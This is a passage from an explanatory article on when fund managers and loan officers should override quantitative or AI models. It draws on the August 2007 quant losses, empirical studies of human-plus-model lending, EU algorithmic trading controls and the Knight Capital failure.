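A coefficient of 0.09 is three times the model's. For simple calls on whether a share will beat the market, that coefficient means being right 54.5% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the model. A skilled person might well manage that, but a firm would need about five years of results to distinguish this much skill from luck.

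The form of an override strongly affects how much it lowers the transfer coefficient. Suppose all the model's positions are equally large and the manager overrides some of them for reasons unrelated to their later returns. Vetoing 36% of them lowers the coefficient to 0.8. Reversing positions, such as buying where the model would sell short, lowers it to 0.8 after only 10%. Halving 36% of the positions lowers it only to 0.96. If she halves every position, the coefficient stays at 1 because the fund still holds them in the model's proportions. Return and volatility both halve, so the information ratio doesn't change. This is a good argument for resizing positions rather than vetoing them, and for cutting total risk when the manager's worry is a general one.

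These figures depend on the law's strong assumptions that every bet is independent and equally well informed, that the fund measures risk correctly, and that it trades for free. The 2,500 bets could be monthly forecasts for about 200 companies, but those wouldn't all be independent. With only 400 independent bets, the model's information ratio would be 0.6, and human bets would need a coefficient of about 0.04 to make up for a transfer coefficient of 0.8. As with vetoes, people need less skill to improve on a weaker model.

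### August 2007

In August 2007, many quantitative funds lost money at the same time, and their managers had to decide within days or hours whether to cut positions. Khandani and Lo (2007) reconstructed the week in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* using a simple strategy. Each day it bought American shares that had lagged the average the day before and shorted those that had beaten it. They assumed leverage of 8 to 1, so $25 million of investors' money supported $100 million of purchases and $100 million of short positions.

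The strategy lost 4.64% on Tuesday (August 7), 11.33% on Wednesday and 11.43% on Thursday, then gained 23.67% on Friday. The table shows the sum of these daily returns for five possible decisions, ignoring trading costs. The last column shows what the sum would have been if Friday had brought another loss as large as Thursday's.

| Decision | Four-day result | Result if Thursday's loss had repeated on Friday |
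|---|---|---|
| Hold everything | −3.7% | −38.8% |
| Halve positions before Thursday | −9.9% | −27.4% |
| Close everything before Thursday | −16.0% | −16.0% |
| Halve positions before Friday | −15.6% | −33.1% |
| Close everything before Friday | −27.4% | −27.4% |

A manager who closed everything on Wednesday night avoided Thursday's loss of 11.4 points but missed Friday's gain of 23.7 points, ending about 12 points worse off than one who kept the positions. A manager who waited until Thursday night to close took all of the losses and missed the recovery.

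Khandani and Lo note that holding on took credit lines as well as fortitude. After losing 27.4%, the fund in the example would have had about $18 million left to support the same $200 million of positions, raising its leverage to 11 to 1. To get back to 8 to 1, it would have had to close more than a quarter of its positions. Khandani and Lo argue that many funds cut their exposure before Thursday's opening, some by choice and some because they had exceeded their lenders' limits. These cuts were prudent for each fund but together caused much of Thursday's loss.

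Before leverage, the strategy had lost 6.85% in three days, or 7.6 standard deviations based on the previous year's returns. The size of the loss alone suggested that the strategy was broken, but other evidence pointed to a temporary cause. The S&P 500 rose on both Tuesday and Wednesday, and the losses fell almost entirely on funds that used quantitative models, which suggested that one or more large funds with similar holdings were selling in a hurry. In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) cite research by an analyst, Rothman, who attributed the losses to funds reducing their leverage. He first released it on August 9, the day before the rebound. A manager who read it that evening had a good reason to keep her positions, although she couldn't learn from it when the selling would stop.

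The rebound didn't settle whether the strategies were still worth running. In simulations for their follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo found that portfolios that bought cheap shares and shorted expensive ones had been declining since the start of July. They also found signs that funds kept unwinding such portfolios until the end of the year. They had no access to any fund's positions for either paper and describe their explanations as tentative.

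The best time to reduce risk was before August. The simple strategy's average daily return before leverage had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, as competitors moved in and markets changed. A fund that wanted to match its 1998 returns would have needed leverage of almost 9 to 1, up from 2 to 1. At 2 to 1, a fund would have lost 6.85% over the three bad days, and most managers could have held their positions until Friday.

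The best-documented decision concerns Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund. According to Institutional Investor's *Dog Days of Alpha*, the fund gained 6.4% in the first half of 2007, then lost more than 30% in a single week of August. The firm said on August 13 that it had reduced the fund's risk and leverage, and that it and outside investors would add $3 billion, as reported in International Business Times' *Goldman, others investing $3 billion in hedge fund*. The fund had $3.6 billion before the new money. Goldman Sachs (2007) called the investment an attractive opportunity and said it had also cut risk and leverage in two other funds, Global Alpha and North American Equity Opportunities.

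Adding money reduces leverage without selling anything. Raising the fund's capital from $3.6 billion to $6.6 billion would cut its leverage by about 45% if its positions stayed the same. Goldman added money partly to relieve the pressure for further cuts, according to a summary by the rating agency DBRS in Investment Executive. The fund gained 12% in the following week, according to InvestmentNews' *Troubled Goldman fund on upswing* (2007), but an investor who had lost 30% was still down about 22%. The reports don't give the dates of the earlier cuts, so we can't calculate from them how much of the August 10 rebound the fund missed. Most funds don't have a parent company that can put in $2 billion over a weekend, as Goldman did.

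Svetlova and Arnoldi think something like August 2007 could happen again if AI systems herd. Quantitative managers placed similar bets in 2007 partly because they applied similar methods to the same historical data, and machine-learning models trained on shared data could also lead to similar bets. A model that uses only its own forecasts can't detect that competitors are being forced to sell, so brokers' reports of forced selling are especially useful when deciding how much total risk to take.

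### Removing a correction

Corrections to trading models usually stay private, but many large banks publish corrections to their loan-loss models in their accounts. Under the international accounting standard IFRS 9, banks set money aside for expected losses before borrowers default. Their models multiply the chance of default by the amount owed and by the share of it that the bank would lose. Staff then add or subtract an amount, called an overlay, where they think the models are wrong.

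Staff might override a model because a risk is too new to appear in the data, or because they have found a fault in the model and haven't repaired it yet. The pandemic provided another reason. Unemployment and output moved in ways that would normally mean mass defaults, but government support and payment holidays kept many borrowers from defaulting. Staff had to judge how many defaults the support had prevented and how many it had only delayed.

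Suppose a bank has lent €10 billion, expects 2% of the loans to default and would lose 40% of the money on those that do. Using its model, the bank sets aside €80 million. Energy prices then jump, and the staff believe that 5% of the loans to heavy energy users will default, rather than 2%. These loans total €1 billion, so they add an overlay of €1 billion × 3% × 40%, or €12 million.

A year later, the model has been trained on recent defaults and estimates these borrowers' chance of default at 4%. The bank should now cut the overlay to €4 million, since the model's own figure has risen by €8 million. If the bank keeps the full €12 million, it counts €8 million of expected losses twice. It can remove the overlay entirely once the model fully covers the risk, the loans default and the bank records the actual losses, or energy prices fall enough that the risk passes.

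Banks have an incentive to mistime overlays. Releasing an overlay raises reported profit, so managers may be tempted to build one up in a good year and release it in a bad one. Auditors and supervisors can challenge this more easily if staff wrote down at the start what the overlay was for and what would end it.

The manager of the pump trade needs the same discipline. She cut the purchase because she thought investors might not have absorbed the news yet. If the shares fall 6 points behind the market the following week, investors probably have absorbed it, and her reason for holding fewer shares is gone. The model's momentum input will have fallen with the price, which may already lower the next forecast. If it does and she keeps her cut in place, the fund will count the executive's departure twice.

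## Measuring whether overrides improve results

The manager will remember that she cut the purchase if the pump maker's shares fall, but she may not if they rise. To find out whether her corrections help, a fund has to record each one before anyone knows the outcome, then calculate what the model's original recommendation would have earned.

### The override log and the paper portfolio

Software can fill in most of a log entry, so the manager needs only a minute or two to add her reasons. For the pump trade, the entry might read:

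| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model's output | Forecast of 2% above the market over one month, proposed holding of €15 million |
| Decision | €5 million, with the other €10 million left in cash |
| Reason | The executive behind the best-selling line is leaving, and the model has no data on departures |
| Expected effect | 6 points off the share price, with a one-in-four chance that the price doesn't yet reflect it |
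| Expiry | End of the month, or earlier if the shares fall 6 points behind the market |
| Circumstances | She had seen the model's forecast, it was the ninth she checked that morning, and the model lost money last month |

The expiry date reminds her to remove the correction. It also fixes when the fund will measure the result, so she can't wait for a day on which the cut looks clever. The gain from one override is:

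gain = (actual holding − model's holding) × (share's return − return on what the fund held instead)

Suppose the market rises 3% over the month and the pump maker falls 3%. With the €10 million in cash earning nothing, the cut saved the fund €300,000. If she had spread the money over the fund's other shares and they had also risen 3%, the gain would have been €600,000. If the pump maker had instead risen 5%, as the model's forecast implied, the cut would have cost €500,000 with the money in cash, or €200,000 with the money in the other shares. A manager who leaves money in cash is also betting against the market, and that bet should be recorded in the log separately from her view of the company.

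Overrides can affect one another, so the fund should also simulate the portfolio without them. The software simulates every trade the model proposes and values the resulting holdings each day alongside the real ones. The difference in return is the combined effect of all the overrides. The simulation has to include trading costs because, as Buczynski, Cuzzolin and Sahakian point out in *A review of machine learning experiments in equity investment decision-making* (2021), they can turn even an impressive simulated profit into a real loss. Even with costs included, the simulation usually overstates the model's return, because simulated orders don't move prices.

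The paper and real portfolios also diverge over time. After six months of overrides, the optimiser would be trading from holdings the real fund doesn't have. Resetting the paper portfolio to match the real one each month isolates that month's overrides, but it misses the benefit of overrides that take longer to pay off. A fund can run both versions, since neither takes much work.

### How many overrides it takes

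Suppose the fund logs 200 overrides in a year. They gain 0.1% on average, as a percentage of the money moved, and the individual results have a standard deviation of 3%. The standard error of the average is 3% ÷ √200, or 0.21%, so the gain is less than half a standard error above zero. To reach two standard errors, the fund would need:

overrides needed = (2 × standard deviation ÷ average gain)² = (2 × 3 ÷ 0.1)² = 3,600

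| Average gain per override | Independent overrides needed | Time at 200 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,600 | 18 years |
| 0.2% | 900 | 4.5 years |
| 0.3% | 400 | 2 years |
| 0.5% | 144 | 9 months |
| 1.0% | 36 | 2 months |

As with the drift tests, these numbers give only about an even chance of detecting a true gain. The fund would need roughly 7,300 overrides for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.1%.

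Overrides made for the same reason provide less information than independent ones. If the manager makes them in groups of ten, and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, then 200 overrides provide as much information as 200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 54, independent ones. The fund can recover some precision by comparing each share's return with similar companies' returns instead of the whole market's. If that lowers the standard deviation from 3% to 2%, the number of overrides needed to detect a 0.1% gain falls from 3,600 to 1,600.

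A fund can still detect large effects in a year's log. An average loss of 0.5% over 200 overrides is more than two standard errors below zero. The fund can therefore identify a manager whose overrides do serious damage long before it can confirm that another manager is slightly better than the model.

### Overrides happen in unusual cases

Suppose the manager reviews 1,000 purchases of equal size in a year and halves the 200 that worry her most. The 800 she leaves alone beat the market by 0.5% on average, and the 200 she halves lag it by 1%. Her cuts helped, because they halved the fund's shortfall on those 200 purchases. Someone who compared only the two groups might blame her for the weaker returns on the positions she cut. To measure the effect of her overrides, the fund has to compare her decision with the model's proposal for the same share.

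Even that comparison applies only to the cases she chose. She presumably started with the clearest ones, so halving another 200 positions would probably help less and might hurt.

A lender that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, whereas a fund can see how a share performed after deciding not to buy it. Researchers who study lending therefore have to estimate the missing outcomes or randomly assign who may override the model.

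### Loan officers with the final say

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, estimated them for a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. From 2021 to mid-2023, the lender's AI model decided every application alone. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the model could not charge risky borrowers enough and rejected so many that the company's growth suffered. The company then hired loan officers to make the final decisions. The model now recommends whether to approve each loan, along with the amount, term and interest rate. Before deciding, a loan officer meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee handling the application.

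The officers lent more generously than the model recommended. In the 18,490 loans from 2024 that Chen and colleagues analysed, the officers approved an average of 161,846 yuan at 14.5% interest, compared with the model's 126,947 yuan at 18.2%. The model had recommended refusing 60.9% of the loans the officers approved.

Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' decisions earned 13,153 yuan per loan and that the model's terms would have earned 13,377. The average difference (officers minus model) was −0.495% of the amount lent. The median was 0.02%, and the officers did better than the model on 52% of loans, so a minority of very bad decisions pulled the average down. Even after they capped the most extreme 1% of differences at each end, the differences ranged from −27% to 11%.

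The standard deviation was 6.8%. Assuming the loans are independent, the average of −0.495% across 18,490 loans is nearly ten standard errors from zero. The same average across only 200 loans would have been about one standard error from zero, too close to distinguish from chance.

But the estimate of the model's profit has errors that a large sample doesn't remove. Chen and colleagues scaled each real loan to the size the model had recommended and applied the model's interest rate. This assumes that a borrower who accepted 14.5% would also have accepted 18% and repaid just as reliably. For three-fifths of the loans, the model had advised against lending, so following its advice would have freed the money for other borrowers. Chen and colleagues also had no data on applications that officers refused, some of which might have been profitable. The −0.495% is therefore weak evidence that the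 company would have earned more without its officers.

Their comparison of better and worse decisions is more informative, because errors in the estimate probably affect both similarly. The table converts their main results into percentage points of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Change in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted that the borrower's family would help | 7.7% | +0.86 |
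| Officer explained a lawsuit involving the borrower | 8.3% | +0.60 |
| Officer wrote long comments | 26.9% | +0.52 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.39 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | 5.0% | −1.05 |
| Officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues | 55.1% | −0.70 |
| Officer had little experience of the industry | 21.6% | −0.68 |
| Last working hour on a Friday | 2.9% | −0.63 |
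| Half hour before dinner | 8.0% | −0.37 |

The last two rows are the least reliable. When Chen and colleagues analysed all the circumstances together, the Friday effect became marginal and the dinner effect was no longer significant.

Incentives also mattered. In July 2024, the company began to judge officers on two equally weighted measures, how many loans they approved and how many of their recent loans had defaulted. In the second half of the year, facts about families and lawsuits added more to profit, and shared origins no longer did significant harm. But officers' contribution on complicated applications got worse, perhaps because the new policy demanded more careful thought.

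A portfolio manager may gain less than a loan officer from facts the model lacks. The officer can learn in a private meeting that a client's son will help pay the interest, while the manager mostly reads news that her competitors can read too. The circumstances that make a loan officer's overrides worse apply to managers more readily than this advantage does, since managers also get tired, know people at the companies they trade and feel pressure to look busy. The override log should therefore record how many forecasts the manager had checked that morning and any personal tie she has to the company.

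*Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriting, with default rates 6.8% lower. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. The experiment compared people with an algorithm, so it doesn't measure the effect of overrides. But its findings are consistent with the Chinese result for borrowers with several loans, and they are a warning for managers, who are most tempted to step in when a case looks difficult.

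### Randomising who may override

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) avoided having to estimate missing outcomes by running a randomized experiment with 428 lenders, all suppliers that let business customers pay after delivery. The lenders used a platform whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. In December 2018, a random half received a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit, and the rest saw only the recommendation.

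Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the model by 18% more than the others did. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and moved credit towards customers the model rated as riskier, without lending more in total. Over the next two months, the share of their credit that went from on time to up to 30 days late fell by 13% more than in the other group. The published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), also reports larger declines in credit risk for lenders with the slider.

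The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, on which the model probably had little data. The slider made no detectable difference for private companies that had accounts. Where several lenders competed for the same customer, lenders with the slider had worse payment results. But their sales orders grew by 68% more than the other group's, so they may have accepted late payments to win business. If the decisions in the log had been scored only on credit risk, these would have been counted as mistakes. A fund can make the same error if it judges an override by return when the manager was trying to reduce risk.

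This is the best evidence here that people can improve on a model, but it is narrow. Both groups could depart from the recommendations, and the average loan differed from the recommended limit by 62%, so the experiment compared lenders who had more freedom with lenders who had less. The platform didn't save the slider settings, so Costello and colleagues had to infer overrides from the amounts lent. Two months is a short period, and one of the three researchers sat on the platform's advisory board. The slider may have helped simply by making lenders look again at each customer.

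Encouraging people to question a model may also help. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when urged to evaluate AI recommendations critically, according to his university's publication ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026).

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) found no clear evidence that bankers improved or harmed an AI's advice. They asked 27 bankers at a large German savings bank to judge ten personal loans each as possible investments for customers. The bankers gave a first opinion, saw the AI's estimate of the risk and then gave their final advice, which agreed with the AI's 70% of the time. On average, the bankers' final advice was 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's (p = 0.23).

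Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not compromise quality, but the p-value implies a 95% range from roughly 8 points worse to 2 points better, so a substantial loss is still possible. Customers followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker had been involved, especially for riskier loans. The evidence suggests this was due more to emotional trust than to a belief that the advice was better. A bank might therefore keep bankers in the process for commercial reasons even if they don't improve accuracy.

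### Analysts and language models

Analysts forecast earnings and share prices but don't usually place trades. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an AI analyst that predicted share returns better than most human analysts. The analysts did better when institutional knowledge mattered, such as for companies that were in financial distress or had many intangible assets, and the AI did better when information was plentiful and clear. The researchers then added the analysts' forecasts to the model's inputs. The combined model beat 57.8% of the analysts' forecasts and did better than the AI alone in most years, according to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023).

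In this arrangement the model produces the final output, which is nearly the reverse of an override. The combination also substantially reduced extreme errors, whereas the Chinese loan officers, who made the final decision themselves, produced a long tail of extreme losses. The two settings differ in too many ways to attribute that contrast to the order of decisions alone. Still, a fund with a good log could try the same approach by using its manager's recorded forecasts as an input and letting the model learn when to give them weight.

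Analysts' judgement also suffers when they have too much to process. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, examined 46,853 report-company pairs from before and after the data provider FactSet added generative AI to its platform. Reports that cited FactSet afterwards drew on 26% more distinct sources. Their forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts', mainly among analysts who covered complicated portfolios, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on one day. A machine-learning model given the same information showed no such decline. Xue and colleagues observed which reports cited FactSet, but not whether anyone used or rejected the AI's output. Their result still suggests that a manager would override better by checking fewer forecasts, and that giving her more material on each one may make her overrides worse.

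Recent experiments with language models are harder to interpret. *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026) compares shares screened by a language model alone with shares screened by the model and human analysts. The best Sharpe ratio was 0.61 with the model alone and 0.37 with the analysts included. Luck probably inflates both figures, because each is the highest of many portfolios. In one family of portfolios, however, including the analysts improved every result.

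*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) reports the opposite for Spanish share portfolios over ten months. The strongest results came from structured prompts combined with repeated review and human oversight. The experiment introduced human oversight and better prompting together, so it can't separate their effects. Structured prompts alone had an information ratio of 0.58, but a ratio measured over ten months has a standard error of about 1.1.

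### Private investors and a formula

The best-known comparison between following a system and choosing among its picks involves private investors and a simple formula rather than machine learning. The fund manager Joel Greenblatt published a formula that ranks companies by return on capital and by earnings relative to price. His firm then offered clients either an account in which they picked shares from the formula's list and decided when to trade, or one in which the firm bought top-ranked shares from that list on a fixed schedule.

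| Two-year result, as Greenblatt reported it | Return |
|---|---|
| Clients who chose for themselves, after expenses | 59.4% |
| Accounts on the fixed schedule, after expenses | 84.1% |
| S&P 500 | 62.7% |

Greenblatt (2012), in *Why Retail Investors Find it Tough to Beat the Market*, attributes part of the gap of almost 25 points to the shares that clients avoided. They passed over companies whose problems they had read about in the newspaper, and many of those companies became the biggest winners. The manager of the pump trade cut her purchase for a similar reason. The clients also held more cash or stopped updating their portfolios after losses, and bought more after gains. Greenblatt doesn't say how much of the gap came from avoiding particular companies and how much from timing the market. The override log should record these two kinds of decision separately.

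The clients also chose their own group, and over 90% took the managed option. The few who chose to pick shares themselves may have differed from the rest in wealth, patience or appetite for risk. Greenblatt's firm ran the managed accounts, so he had a commercial interest in the conclusion.

The comparison with the S&P 500 may overstate the formula's merit. LeCompte found that over the 27 months ending in June 2011, the managed portfolios did not materially outperform two index funds, one holding the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts and the other holding smaller companies. Clients who departed from the list may therefore have missed little more than a rebound in smaller shares. In a master's thesis, Kreft found that the formula earned excess returns until 2009 but not between 2010 and 2021. Overriding it would probably have cost investors much less in those later years, even if their judgement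 had been no better.

### Why comparing funds doesn't answer the question

Comparing the returns of systematic funds with those of discretionary funds, where people choose the investments, does not isolate the effect of overrides. A discretionary manager may have no model to override, and a systematic fund's published return includes the effect of its overrides. If a systematic fund earns 8% and a discretionary one earns 6%, the systematic fund's model might have earned 10% or 5% without overrides. The two funds may also hold different assets and take different risks.

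Sorting funds by how much they rely on a model makes it harder to measure whether overrides improve results. Buczynski and colleagues looked for funds in which machine learning makes most of the investment decisions and found very few. They excluded funds such as Man AHL that use it as one tool among several, where staff probably have more opportunities to correct a model.

### Overriding a model because it was wrong last time

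Some overrides have little to do with the company in question. Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm, even when it is more accurate than they are. Yang and colleagues cite 2015 work by Dietvorst and colleagues that attributes this reluctance to a lower tolerance for an algorithm's errors. Chen and colleagues suggest that staff may also override a model to demonstrate their value and keep their jobs. People can also trust a model too much. Yang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters screened applicants less well because they relied too heavily on a good AI.

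Greenblatt's clients who gave up on the formula after it did poorly for a while may have been showing algorithm aversion, but investors also leave ordinary funds after poor returns. He mentions a mutual fund that gained 18% a year over a decade while its average investor, weighted by money invested, lost 11% a year by buying and selling at the wrong times.

A fund can use its own log to check whether a manager overrides the model more often after it loses money. Suppose she overrides 20 of 200 forecasts in months after the model made money, and 40 of 200 in months after it lost money. If the decisions are independent, the difference is about 2.8 standard errors. The fund can therefore detect a change in her behaviour from 400 forecasts, although it would need thousands of overrides to detect a small effect on profit.

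The change may still be justified, because a model that has drifted needs more correction. The fund should therefore read the reasons she recorded for the overrides she made after losses. If in most cases she wrote only that the model had been wrong lately, she should have cut total risk instead of overriding the model.

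## Meeting trading rules on limits, monitoring and stopping

The European Union's trading rules are meant to stop a faulty algorithm from ruining the firm that runs it or disrupting the market. They require firms to limit the size, speed and price of orders, and to have people ready to stop the algorithm. They don't require the manager to correct her model's forecast for the pump maker, or to leave it alone. A strategy that loses a little money every day through ordinary orders at ordinary prices can comply with all of them. Svetlova and Arnoldi suggest that people sometimes override models because regulators require it, but these rules mainly require firms to be able to stop an algorithm.

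### Which trading the rules cover

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires firms to keep their trading systems resilient, set limits and prevent mistaken orders. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, sets out the details.

On 26 February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national market regulators, explained how it interprets these rules in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing is not binding, and firms that depart from it don't have to explain why. It draws on a review of firms' pre-trade controls that ESMA and the national regulators carried out together. ESMA and Linklaters' *MiFID II* date that review to 2024, while Global Relay's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* dates it to 2022. According to ESMA, the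 review followed a flash crash in the Nordic countries in 2022, which is probably where the earlier date comes from.

MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. ESMA applies this definition even when a trader has to approve each order, because an algorithm still chose the price or quantity. In its reading, trading falls outside the definition only if a person determines every parameter. This gives little weight to the words "limited or no human intervention", and a court might read them differently. But if approval alone took trading outside the definition, a firm could avoid the rules by having someone approve every order without reviewing it.

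The manager herself chose to buy €5 million of pump shares, but the purchase is still algorithmic trading because an algorithm splits the order and times each piece. It wouldn't be if she had only read the model's forecast and a trader had placed the order by hand. If the fund sends the order to a broker whose algorithm executes it, the broker has to comply with the trading rules. An investment firm that buys an algorithm from a supplier and runs it remains fully responsible for it.

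### Why nobody approves each order

A manager can approve a €5 million purchase, but not each of the hundreds of small orders an algorithm splits it into. At 300 orders a second, as in the clearing bank example, reviewing each order for ten seconds would require 3,000 people working without a break. Prices would also have changed by the time they decided.

Firms therefore decide beforehand how large an order can be and how far its price can be from the market price. Software applies those limits to every order, and people deal with the exceptions.

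### The duties in order of use

| Stage | Article of Regulation 2017/589 | What the firm must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 5 to 7 | Check that the algorithm does nothing unintended and doesn't contribute to disorderly trading | Before launch and before each substantial update |
| Controlled deployment | 8 | Limit the number of shares or other instruments, the orders, the positions and the trading venues | Before launch |
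| Pre-trade controls | 15 | Block orders with an extreme price, value or size, and limit the number of messages | Before an order reaches the exchange |
| Real-time monitoring | 16 | Have the trader and an independent risk function watch for disorderly trading | Throughout trading, with alerts within five seconds |
| Kill function | 12 | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders | Immediately |
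| Self-assessment | 9 and 10 | Review all of this and test the systems at twice the highest volume of the past six months | Every year |

**Testing.** The firm must keep most of its algorithm testing away from its live systems, and someone designated by senior management must authorise the launch. It must also record each material change to the software, including who made it and who approved it. With machine learning, it can be hard to say what counts as a change. ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which a firm should consider testing again, and warns that small recalibrations can add up. If each monthly retraining makes an algorithm's typical order 5% larger, its orders will be about 80% larger after a year, even though no single change looked important.

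**Controlled deployment.** The invented fund might at first let a new execution algorithm trade shares in 20 companies on two exchanges, with no order above €50,000 and no position above €2 million. An algorithm can pass every test and still behave differently once other traders react to its orders, and low limits reduce the fund's losses if that happens.

Besides limits on single orders, firms' pre-trade controls need a throttle that counts how often a strategy has repeated itself. After a set number of repetitions, the software disables the strategy until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This stops a faulty strategy even if nobody has noticed the fault, and a person then decides whether to restart it.

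Limits on individual orders aren't enough when an algorithm splits a large order into pieces. Suppose it divides the €5 million pump order into 500 pieces of €10,000, and the firm blocks any piece above €20,000. If a fault makes the algorithm continue after the order is complete, it could send 5,000 pieces, worth €50 million in total, without any being blocked. ESMA therefore expects firms to also apply limits to the original order and to the running total of the pieces.

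**Real-time monitoring.** Independent risk staff must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. ESMA says the head of the trading desk doesn't count as independent. At 300 orders a second, an alert that takes five seconds to arrive may come after 1,500 orders, before anyone has begun to react. Monitoring can limit the damage from an error that gets past the pre-trade controls, but it is too slow to replace them.

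**Kill function.** The firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order, so it can cancel one algorithm's orders without cancelling everyone's. Cancelling doesn't reverse completed trades, and a faulty algorithm can send new orders a moment later. Article 14 therefore requires the firm to have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm itself without causing disorderly trading, and to test them every year.

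**Self-assessment.** The risk management function writes the annual report, internal auditors check it where the firm has them, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies.

### Artificial intelligence in the annual review

Neither MiFID II nor the regulation specifically addresses AI, and the EU's AI Act doesn't currently treat algorithmic trading as a high-risk use. ESMA wants national regulators to look at how each firm considers its use of AI in its annual self-assessment.

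Article 2 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms operate. ESMA also infers from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. This goes further than the article. A compliance officer can know a neural network's inputs, its retraining schedule and the limits on its orders without knowing why it forecast 2% for the pump maker. Hansen and Borch's interviews suggest that sometimes nobody knows. A firm with such a network could reasonably argue that it meets Article 2, but it should expect questions.

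ESMA's advice on limits is easier to follow. A firm setting its pre-trade controls should consider the full range of signals a model could produce, including signals from deep learning and generative AI. A model that has never proposed a holding above 3% of the fund might propose 30% after its inputs move outside the training data. A firm that bases its controls only on past orders may not have considered what would happen in that case.

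### Hard blocks, soft blocks and blocked orders

ESMA interprets the rules as requiring hard blocks, and it strongly recommends soft blocks. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader before an order reaches the hard limit. Suppose the fund sets a soft block at €16 million and a hard block at €30 million. A trader who types €150 million instead of €15 million can't send the order, while one who types €25 million gets a warning and can dismiss it. ESMA recommends that dismissing a warning take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details.

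A block is hard only if traders can't dismiss it, evade it by splitting the order, or override it with a colleague's consent. Risk management and compliance have to be involved in any change to the limit.

Sometimes a blocked order is correct. If the fund receives a large investment and wants to buy €35 million of one company's shares, Article 15(6) allows an exception:

1. The trader requests an exception for this particular trade.
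2. Risk management verifies the request.
3. A designated individual authorises it.
4. The exception ends with the trade, and the €30 million limit applies to the next order.

The regulation reserves this procedure for exceptional circumstances. ESMA also expects firms to review the limit thoroughly before anyone overrides a hard block, and to have written instructions for what to do when the same block triggers repeatedly. A fund that needs an exception every week should change its limit. The risk manager and the person who authorises the trade need to establish that the firm means to place the order and can bear the risk, but they don't have to judge whether the shares will rise.

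Rushing a rejected order back to the market can itself cause a loss. The *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup's London broker, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms, describes an example from May 2018. A client wanted the broker to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price, to move a position from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, with no limit on the price. They didn't notice until after the market closed that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The purchase pushed the price up, the price fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million. The exchange had set this limit, not Citigroup, but anyone reviewing an order blocked by a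 firm's own limits should also check whether a related order is blocked.

### The American rule and Knight Capital

The American market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010, covers brokers with direct access to exchanges, whether they trade for clients or for themselves. Brokers must have controls "reasonably designed" to prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have the wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The European regulation has more specific requirements, such as five-second alerts and stress tests at double the peak volume. But the American rule puts more personal responsibility on the chief executive, who must certify every year that the controls comply.

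The SEC first enforced its market access rule against Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces Knight's trading failure to old code in its order router, the program that splits clients' orders and sends them to exchanges. Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once a client's order was complete, and didn't retest Power Peg.

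In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician installed the code on only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required anyone to.

On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked properly, but the eighth activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies.

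Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen showed no limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion. Together, these positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at the account's limit could have stopped the router almost at once.

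Instead, the technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to run Power Peg too.

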